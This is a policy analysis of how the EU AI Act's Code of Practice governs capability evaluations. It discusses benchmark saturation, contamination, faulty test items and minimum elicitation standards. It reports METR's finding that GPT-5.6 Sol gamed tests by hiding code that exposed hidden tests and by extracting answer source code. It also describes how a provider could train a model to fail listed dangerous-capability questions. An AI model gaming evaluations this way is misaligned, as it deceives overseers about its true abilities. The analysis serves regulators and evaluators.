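The 2025 comparison has no middle. Three providers reported several techniques each, and the institute found nothing on elicitation from the other five.

The three also differed in how much detail they gave. Anthropic reported results for five attempts per question in a virology test and revised its prompts after studying the model's failures. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking exercises, but did not specify in its system card (the report published with a model) which tests used the helpful-only version, the harness or special prompts. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests. For tests of machine-learning research, it reported 43 runs of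 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in each case. These entries show that a provider used a technique, but not whether it used it well.

A provider marked "Not mentioned" may still have run a proper test. Some companies may keep their methods secret from competitors or from people who would misuse them. Several of the models, including R1 and Llama 4, came out before the EU duties began, and according to Arab48, models already on the market by that time have a transition period. R1 may not be in the regulated class, since Epoch AI's list of models above the Act's computing threshold includes nothing from DeepSeek. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish a summary of their reports, with "high-level descriptions" of the results, if that is necessary to deal with systemic risk. A provider could therefore comply fully without telling the public how many attempts it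 allowed.

Gaps of this kind are also common throughout the field, so a missing detail is weak evidence of bad faith. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and reports systematic gaps in what evaluators disclose.

The comparison only weakly supports the idea that inexperience explains weak evaluation. Meta and Alibaba are among the world's largest technology companies and could afford any test that Anthropic runs. If their elicitation was as limited as their disclosures, they either chose not to build the expertise or had other reasons for doing so little.

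Signing the Code also doesn't guarantee a good grade. Meta has not signed the safety chapter, yet it scored higher than Mistral and xAI, which have. The 2026 index credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and scheming, and criticises xAI for publishing no data on whether its models can do AI research.

But these grades measure elicitation only loosely. The index's elicitation indicator is about how openly a company discloses its strategy, and the experts could weight the six indicators as they liked. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify company claims and that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice. It sent the companies a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return. All four received a D- or an F for risk assessment, which may partly reflect their failure to respond.

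### Templates and borrowed words

A provider that needs a respectable framework quickly can start from a published example. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample of the document in which the Code's signatories describe how they manage systemic risk. It follows the Code closely and is written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer. It is in the public domain, so any company may copy it.

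In the November 2025 version of its sample, METR writes, "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art", and adds that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Code commits signatories to a state-of-the-art framework, so a provider that copied the sample word for word would be relying on a text that METR itself does not think meets that standard.

The wording is still impressive. The summary of the METR version from August 2025 promises "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating model capabilities". Larkfield could paste that sentence into its framework and still run its benchmark once, with the safeguards on, and someone who read only the framework would find nothing wrong.

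Even a precise promise leaves room for weak testing. In the same sample, a model reaches the danger tier for hacking when, after elicitation, it can solve half of the challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company could therefore keep its model below the tier, and avoid the tier's safeguards, by testing with a small token budget, without changing the framework.

METR left gaps in its sample for each company to fill. In bracketed notes, it asks the company to justify when tests take place and warns that the suggested protections "may not actually be sufficient". A careless provider could delete the notes without doing that work. The sample is still useful because it saves a small company legal fees and makes the company less likely to overlook a whole duty. The later version also has a key that marks which passages come from the Code and which from California law.

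Real frameworks can have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50 per cent on whether its elicitation would match the efforts of real attackers. It received that score because it lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but doesn't give evidence that they are enough or link them to what attackers would do. The company may have done this analysis and left it out of the framework, so an official would need the test records to find out.

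### A fixed threshold and a growing number of providers

The problem could become more common. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had planned for only about 5 to 15 providers, but they warned in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models. As computing gets cheaper, companies well behind the leaders can afford a training run of that size, and they may never have tested a model for dangerous abilities.

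Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above the threshold and 22 more that it can't rule out. Its list ends in mid-2025, so the current number must be higher. Many of the estimates are rough because companies often don't publish how much computation they used for training. Twelve developers built the 33 models, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with 90 per cent confidence, and predicts that growth will accelerate. If there were still about three models per developer, that would mean roughly 35 to 100 developers. This is probably too high, because the big companies keep adding models. But even half as many developers would exceed the number the chairs planned for.

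The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to relieve local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported both revising it and letting providers rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

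Raising the threshold once would not help for long. The same forecast gives 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, so a threshold ten times as high would cut the count only by about half. Epoch AI concludes that rules of this kind must either accommodate many models or use a threshold that rises over time.

The list of signatories is a poor guide to who is covered. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories at the start of August 2025. The European Commission's list of September 2026 has 21, including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Many of these companies have no model on Epoch AI's list. Of the 12 developers with a model on Epoch AI's list, only Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai are among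 those that have not, but the Act still binds them if they offer such a model in the EU.

The Code makes some allowance for companies behind the frontier. A provider does not need outside evaluators if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, which requires, among other conditions, that it score no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks. This is sensible for a model that really is weaker, but a provider could also qualify by mistake if it put less effort into eliciting its new model's abilities than went into testing the reference model. A newcomer may also struggle to use the rule properly, because it must know the reference model's design and abilities well. The Code presumes this knowledge only if the provider built that model or has full information about it.

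### The case for leaving the method open

The best argument for open wording is the record of the leading laboratories. Google DeepMind allowed up to 50 attempts when no regulation specified a number, and it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the EU duty to evaluate took effect. If an early rule had required ten attempts, some managers would have asked why their evaluators needed more. Under an open rule, a team that discovers a better prompt or a fault in its harness can change its method without waiting for an official to amend a list.

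The Code also offers ways to spread that skill. Its recitals encourage providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and signatories have a joint taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. A company without specialists can hire outside evaluators, and may rely on the evaluators' assurance that they have enough staff. Small and mid-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help arranging an external evaluation.

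The Code provides only that the AI Office "may" support such companies, and this help covers external evaluations, not a provider's own weak tests. A provider that goes ahead without an external evaluation because it found no qualified evaluator need only allow for the extra uncertainty. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that evaluators who depend on AI companies for work may give favourable assessments to keep their customers. The Code excludes evaluators that depend financially on the provider, but an evaluator with many clients still has a reason to please each of them.

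Open wording therefore suits providers that are already able and willing to test well, and these providers have built most of the models above the threshold. But weak evaluation is not confined to companies far behind them, where the EU could perhaps tolerate it. Grok-3, from the signatory xAI, had the largest training run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list, and xAI's next model had no disclosed elicitation in the 2025 comparison.

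## Naming benchmarks and test software in the rule

If an official list had named the hacking test Larkfield had to run, the number of attempts and the safeguard settings, an inspector could have found the breach by reading the log, without establishing what the field knew in October 2026. Legislators could put such a list in the AI Act or an annex to it, or the AI Office could publish it as guidance. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) contains no such list, and its Measure 3.2 mentions benchmarks only as one example of an evaluation method.

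### What a list could name

The simplest rule names a benchmark and requires providers to run it and report the score. A stricter rule also sets a threshold, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of the tasks in a hacking benchmark.

With a pass mark, it matters whether the provider wants a high score, as in a test of safe behaviour, or a low one, as in a test of dangerous ability. AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, tests safe behaviour by measuring how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers in 12 hazard categories. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that many models fail it more than 10 per cent of the time.

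A rule could also name software for running evaluations, such as Inspect, which AISI developed, or Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that both come with many public benchmarks already installed. Naming one of these programs would standardise how providers run and log their tests, but not which tests they run. A provider could comply with a rule that required Inspect by using it to run an easy multiple-choice quiz.

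Two providers that run the same benchmark in Inspect may not be running the same test. *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guidelines for Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks built on Inspect, advises developers to tie each benchmark to a fixed version of its data and to record details such as the configuration and why a run ended. But it also advises them to let users replace the data, the agent, the scoring method and the model that does the grading. Researchers need that freedom, but it means a regulator would have to name the configuration as well as the software.

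### What a named test makes easier

A named test makes a breach easier to prove and results easier to compare. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, uses the same set-up to test every model on its public dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. If Larkfield reported 22 per cent on a test where similar models scored about 60 per cent, officials would know to question Larkfield first.

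Uniform settings can understate one model's abilities more than another's, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The International Network suggests that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but may adapt the prompts and settings to each model when measuring the most it can do. A rule could therefore fix the scoring and set only minimum requirements for everything else.

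Inexperienced providers gain the most from a list of named tests. A young company with no biologists can download one and run it within days, although it may not be able to tell whether the result means anything.

### Benchmarks age faster than rules

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the most difficult take days. Tier 4 is the hardest part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13 per cent. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 per cent on a corrected version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6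 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. QbitAI reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

The first and last scores come from different sets of problems. The corrections raised every model's scores, so part of the improvement is due to a better test. But the rankings of the models stayed similar, and no correction could make a test useful again once the best model solves almost all of it.

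Tier 4 also began at the right level of difficulty. El Filali and Bedar cite Ofir Press, the creator of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, who recommends that leading models score between 0.1 and 10 per cent on a new benchmark. Press even suggests questions so hard that a model three times as good would still score zero. Such a test would last longer, but a regulator couldn't use it to tell which of today's models need stronger safeguards, because they would all score zero.

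Legal texts change more slowly. In a statement published in *AI Act Documents*, the Future of Life Institute's online collection, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, "such as every 2 years", with emergency updates only in very rare cases. The table compares these periods with the recent history of three benchmarks, including two coding tests whose faults are described below.

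| Benchmark or text | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The best score rose from about 5% to 97.6%, on a corrected set | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI released it, then advised developers to stop reporting scores | 18 months |
| Code of Practice | The drafters went from first draft to final text | 8 months |
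| Code of Practice | Interval between reviews that the chairs suggested | 2 years |
| Harmonised standard for general-purpose models | None existed on 30 July 2026 | More than 2 years since the Act's adoption |

Suppose a drafter had named SWE-bench Pro in the first draft of a text like the Code, when leading models solved 23 per cent of its tasks. By the final draft, the drafter would have had to consider removing it. If it stayed, providers would keep running it and reporting scores in the eighties or nineties. They would comply fully, but neither they nor the AI Office would learn much about how leading models differ.

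### Errors in the questions

A benchmark can also contain errors from the start. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found a fault in the grading of one problem and in the wording of another. It regraded old answers to the first, and for the second it reran every model that had scored above 10 per cent. Several models' scores changed. In a test of about fifty problems, each is worth about two percentage points, so one faulty problem could easily determine whether a model meets a legal pass mark.

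A much larger correction followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and left 338 problems in the collection. If every error had made the grader reject a correct answer, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 58 per cent on the old version.

Coding benchmarks had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. The model receives a description of each bug and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and discarding the bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one,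 and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Some hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. A model that wrote only correct code and had never seen the answers might therefore score no more than about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. A rule requiring stronger safeguards for models that scored above 85 per cent would have set a threshold that a model could hardly reach without lucky guesses or advance knowledge of the answers.

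OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision classed 200 of the tasks as broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimated that 15 to 24 per cent were unsolvable. Its author reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

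These faults don't all lower the score. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3 per cent of all tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some hidden tests were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A regulator therefore couldn't correct for the errors by adding a fixed number of points to each score.

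All three auditors had an interest in accurate scores, and OpenAI also had a large engineering staff. A public body would need to do the same kind of audit before publishing a legal list that included a benchmark.

### Contamination and training to the test

A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers may memorize them, a problem known as contamination. This is hard to avoid when the questions come from public websites. To measure contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce specific details of some problems or of the original repairs. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about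 the parameter from the software's later release notes.

Hacking benchmarks may have the same weakness. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, reports that the model scored 39 per cent on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Memory could explain much of the difference, since security researchers publish descriptions of old vulnerabilities, but the new tasks may simply be harder.

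Companies sometimes train on benchmark material openly. OpenAI's own technical report confirms that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks, as *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) points out. Naming a benchmark in law would give every provider a reason to prepare for it.

On tests of dangerous ability, providers would have a reason to lower their models' scores rather than raise them. A provider could do this by training its model to refuse or fail the listed questions. Suppose a named biology test has 300 public questions. A provider could train its model to give unhelpful answers to those 300, reducing its score from 70 to 20 per cent, while the model still answered similar questions almost as well as before. The provider might describe this as safety training. Contamination is less worrying on these tests because it raises the score and makes the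 model look more dangerous than it is, which inconveniences the provider but does not endanger the public.

### One model with three scores

Scoring rules can be as important as the questions. METR's main measure of a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, while AISI's figures used an 80 per cent success rate. Vanschoren lists this measure among the emerging tests for loss of control.

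In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

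| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a rule had set a threshold of 24 hours, the model would have been below it by METR's usual method and above it by the other two. Even the usual method doesn't establish that the model was below the threshold, because 24 hours is well within its confidence interval. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

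There is no single correct way to count a model's attempts to cheat on a test. A regulator worried about automated research would not want to credit a model for stealing the answer, but one worried about cyberattacks might, since breaking into a test to find the answer is a form of hacking. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different results even with the same scoring rule.

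METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research work. This was a reasonable judgement by experienced evaluators, but a fixed pass mark would not have allowed it.

### Risks without a good benchmark

A list can only include tests that exist. Prandi and colleagues used a language model, checked against human experts, to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the Code treats as sources of risk. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

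The study shows that a regulator shouldn't just pick the most popular tests. Its six benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning, and it left out coding benchmarks and specialised hacking tests, so it doesn't rule out that better ones exist. Vanschoren describes benchmarks for cybersecurity as fairly mature but those for harmful manipulation and loss of control as still at an early stage. An official list in 2026 could therefore be useful for hacking and nearly empty for loss of control. A provider might then put most of its effort into the risk with the longer list, even if the other risk was greater.

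### Keeping the questions secret

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the questions private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public. AILuminate mixes public and private prompts. A public body such as the AI Office could hold a secret set of questions and use it to check what providers report. If a model scored 20 per cent on the public biology questions and 65 per cent on secret questions of similar difficulty, officials would have good reason to suspect that the provider had trained it to fail the public ones.

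Whoever pays for a benchmark's questions may want to see them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. If access had made no difference, about three of the eight would be expected to come from those 20. The results therefore give no sign that OpenAI benefited, but eight problems are too few to rule it out. Public funding would avoid this concern.

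Using secret questions also exposes them, because a provider that hosts the model can see everything evaluators send to it. The Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without permission, but evaluators would still have to trust the provider to comply or run the model on their own machines.

Secrecy also means that fewer people can find a test's mistakes. FrontierMath was almost entirely private, and its errors remained until 2026. Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be fixed quickly, since SWE-bench Verified was public and its faults remained for 18 months. But a provider that faced a fine because of a secret test would want its own experts to see the questions, which would make them much less useful afterwards. Inexperienced providers also can't learn from a secret test. A public test for providers' own evaluations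 works best alongside a secret one for the regulator's checks.

### Expiry dates and several tests for each risk

A regulator could deal with saturation by giving each listed benchmark an expiry date. Vanschoren recommends that authorities update benchmarks and thresholds every six months, with a standing group of experts to phase tests in and out. SWE-bench Pro would have had one update on that schedule while leading models rose from 23 to 80 per cent, which might have been just enough. An expiry condition would be faster than a date. For example, a benchmark could drop off the list as soon as any model scored above 80 per cent or an audit found more than 5 per cent of its questions faulty.

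Removing a test is easier than replacing it. OpenAI had a successor ready for SWE-bench Verified, but it turned out to be broken too. Vanschoren also recommends that policy explicitly allow providers to replace an evaluation when a better one appears. This would help good providers, but officials would have to decide whether the new test was better, which is the kind of judgement the list was meant to avoid.

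Naming several tests for each risk reduces the damage when one fails. If three hacking tests each had a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. In practice the tests might share a fault. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both used tasks from the histories of real software projects, and both had hidden tests that were too strict. The regulator would do better to choose tests of different kinds, such as a question set, a simulated network and a set of newly written tasks. It should also look at the highest result for each risk, because in an average, a low result from a weak test could hide a high result from a strong one.

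### Using benchmarks to trigger deeper testing

Most of these weaknesses matter less if a high score only starts a closer examination. The International Network considers automated tests particularly valuable as a baseline or screening tool alongside human review. Measure 1.2 of the Code already provides for something similar. Signatories run lighter tests between full risk assessments, and the results can lead to a new full assessment.

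A benchmark score that triggers closer examination stays useful over time. Once all leading models score above it, they all get that examination, which is what a regulator would want as models become more capable. The drawback is some unnecessary testing of models that turn out to be harmless. Faulty questions in the benchmark are also tolerable if the trigger score is low enough for a capable model to reach despite them.

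But benchmarks work safely as a trigger only when a high score adds a duty and a low score removes none. If a low score earns an exemption, providers again benefit from testing badly. Vanschoren's proposal has this problem. All general-purpose models would take a cheap first round of tests, and most of those that scored below a threshold and raised no other warning would skip the more rigorous second round. A provider could avoid the second round by using a clumsy prompt or a small token budget in the first.

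### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Under the Code, a low score can remove duties. If a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, the provider can skip the outside evaluation before release. It also need not give outsiders free access to test the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. It must still run its own evaluations.

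The clause has a sensible purpose. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of the same model and releases them together. If the company can show that the largest is safe, it gains little by repeating everything for the smaller ones. The speaker nevertheless calls the clause "pretty broad ranging".

The "light-weight benchmarks" used for the comparison must be at least state of the art, but each of the faults described above can still make it too easy for a new model to score no higher than its reference model:

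| Fault in the benchmark | Reference model | New model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores 98% | Scores 98%, but is far more capable on harder tasks | Condition met |
| Contamination | Scores 80%, but would score 60% on unseen questions | Scores 75% without having seen the questions | Condition met |
| Faulty questions | Scores 84%, the highest score possible without the answers | Scores 84%, but is more capable | Condition met |

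These scores are invented, but a real benchmark could easily become saturated. Two models that both score close to 100 per cent would then look equally safe, even if one is much safer than the other.

The Code also requires that the provider foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. The provider must allow a safety margin for measurement errors and explain to the AI Office how the model qualifies. A provider that had seen its new model do far better at hacking in everyday use could not honestly rely on a saturated quiz. A saturated benchmark is also hard to defend as state of the art, although the final glossary no longer expressly excludes such tests, as the second draft did.

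Small increases in ability can also add up. The provider may disregard minor gains that cause no material increase in risk, and Appendix 2 does not appear to prevent a model that qualified by comparison from becoming the next reference model. If each new version scored two points higher than the last, the fifth new version would be ten points above the original, and no outside evaluator would have tested the versions in between. An official would have to notice this pattern before challenging it under the requirement that there be no reasonable grounds to doubt the reference model's safety.

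An official list would be most useful for this clause. The AI Office could name the lightweight benchmarks that count for the comparison and accept each one only while the reference model scores between, say, 10 and 80 per cent. It could test both models on secret questions with the same settings. If every benchmark on the list expired, providers would lose the exemption and their models would go through the full process until the Office named new benchmarks.

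## Setting minimum elicitation practices

A rule that names a benchmark fixes the questions, but a provider can still get a low score by using a clumsy prompt, a small token budget or a version of the model that refuses. Another kind of rule leaves the choice of test open and sets a minimum effort for elicitation. It might require ten attempts at every task, whether the task comes from a public benchmark or the provider's own collection. An inspector could check most such requirements against the test log, and the rule would still apply after any one benchmark became saturated.

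Legislators could draw on the elicitation guidance that government institutes and research organisations have published since at least 2024, although none of them wrote it as law.

### What the published guidance covers

The most widely agreed text comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first best-practice document, completed in July 2026. The network wrote it for outside evaluators, not for providers. It covers only existing automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers.

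*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a summary from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists what the network's guidance leaves out: agent tests, red-teaming, human uplift studies, assessments by subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, and "open-world evaluations". The network also gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting results. Most of the evidence about dangerous abilities comes from tests on this list. An agent test, for instance, might have a model use hacking tools to work its way through a simulated company network. The network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. AISI reports that members will give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

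One of the texts the network refers to is AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmarks from NIST, the American standards agency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March. The network's July document still linked to that draft. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and it asked commenters which were existing best practices and which were only emerging. A legislator who copied the list into law would be treating that question as settled. In November NIST opened comments on a separate draft about uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which addresses one of the gaps in the network's document.

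Other guidance covers elicitation in more detail. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist the institute wrote for its own researchers. METR (2024) published an example protocol for agents, in which evaluators tune the model on practice tasks and then run it on separate test tasks with a suitable token budget and number of runs. Separate METR guidelines explain the tuning. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) partly for providers with systemic-risk duties under the AI Act. It groups its suggestions by stage (design, implementation, execution and documentation) and aims them at internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which Appendix 3 of the Code also requires.

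| Guidance | Written for | Tests covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network, July 2026 | Outside evaluators | Existing automated tests of models | Best practice agreed among ten members |
| NIST AI 800-2, January 2026 | Technical staff at developers, users and outside evaluators | Automated benchmarks for models and agents | Initial public draft |
| AISI's protocol | AISI's own researchers | Elicitation experiments in all its main risk areas | Internal checklist, made public |
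| METR, March 2024 | Developers and evaluators | Agent tasks, mainly for autonomous abilities | Example only |
| RAND, May 2025 | Providers, outside evaluators, policymakers and academics | Uplift studies and benchmarks, with some advice for all types | Preliminary suggestions |

None of these texts would work as a rule without changes. The network mostly lists decisions that evaluators should record and justify. For example, it asks them to document whether safeguards were on or off and why. Larkfield, the invented provider that ran its hacking benchmark once with safeguards on, could therefore comply by writing down a reason for leaving them on. The network also recommends several attempts at each item but gives no number, because the right number depends on the evaluator's budget. A legislator would have to turn this advice into minimum requirements and choose the figures.

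### From the first trial to the final score

Much of the sequence is the same across the guidance. AISI has its researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how much a better prompt or tool has improved performance.

The evaluators then equip the model. METR (2024) sets a minimum for agents: the model must be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks that exceed its context window. If the developer has several versions of the model or harness, evaluators should use the one that performs best.

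The next step is tuning, in which evaluators run the model on practice tasks, look at what went wrong, change something and try again. The International Network wants a record of each change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings evaluators later discarded. AISI's researchers also report negative results so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments.

METR's main contribution is a way of deciding which failures to fix. It calls failures "spurious" if they have little to do with ability, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal on ethical grounds. Real failures have no obvious remedy, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also recognises that a fix for one task could do harm on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

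Evaluators should remove every spurious failure, even in the final test. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. Real failures stand if evaluators have tried in good faith to fix them on the practice tasks and have not succeeded. Evaluators can either treat trade-offs as spurious failures and fix them in the final test, or try to fix at least the five most important types on the practice tasks and let any later failures stand. Larkfield's 120 refusals would be spurious failures under this scheme. If the company did not want to rerun those items, it would have to count them as solved and report 164 of 200, or 82 per cent, instead of 22 per cent. Few providers would accept that, so the scheme gives them a strong reason to switch the safeguards off.

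The guidelines also specify that evaluators may stop tuning only after they have fixed all spurious failures and either dealt with every major type of failure, or dealt with the five most important types and found that new ones keep appearing. An outside reviewer can check this by reading the transcripts.

For the final test, METR (2024) says the token budget for a task should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, an attack that takes an expert 20 hours would cost $2,000 in labour, so the agent's budget should be at least $4,000. That is far more than AISI's most expensive hacking attempt, which cost less than $60. The agent will cost less than its budget if it finishes or gets stuck early. Because the budget is set in money, it also buys more tokens as computing gets cheaper.

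Afterwards, someone reads every run that did not get full marks and writes down why it failed. METR lists several warning signs. If a model fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. If its scores on one task, marked out of ten, are 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may keep crashing. If the total falls significantly after researchers exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as evidence that they have gamed the test.

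In the last step, the researchers declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to get a better score.

METR's procedure is the most detailed of the five, but it may also be the least proven. When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The network still recommended the example protocol for agents in 2026.

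### How to divide 200 test items

The network's document gives its clearest figures on how to keep tuning from inflating the final score. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on the same 46 items they use for the final score, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with every prompt. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 64 per cent on average, by luck alone.

The International Network therefore recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets. Evaluators use 2 to 5 items to explore how the model behaves and 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning. They use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only once, to produce the reported score. With Larkfield's 200 items, that could mean 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test.

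However, 46 items give an imprecise result. For a score near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n), where n is the number of items. This margin is about 14 percentage points with 46 items and about 7 with all 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The table shows some other ways to divide the same test.

| Exploration | Tuning | Final test | Margin at a score of 50% |
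|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 46 | 14.4 points |
| 4 | 100 | 96 | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 50 | 146 | 8.1 points |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 6.9 points |

The bottom row has the smallest margin of error but allows no tuning, so it gives a precise measurement of a poorly prompted model. Evaluators have to decide how many items they need to find a good prompt and fix the harness. If the main faults show up within 50 items, using another 100 for tuning adds little and makes the final result less certain.

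The network makes a similar point in a footnote, which says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters most. With 2,000 items, the same proportions would put about 1,500 into tuning and leave 460 for the final test, giving a margin of error of 4.6 points. If 150 were enough for tuning, the final set could have 1,846 items and the margin would fall to 2.3 points. A legal clause should therefore require separate sets without fixing the percentages.

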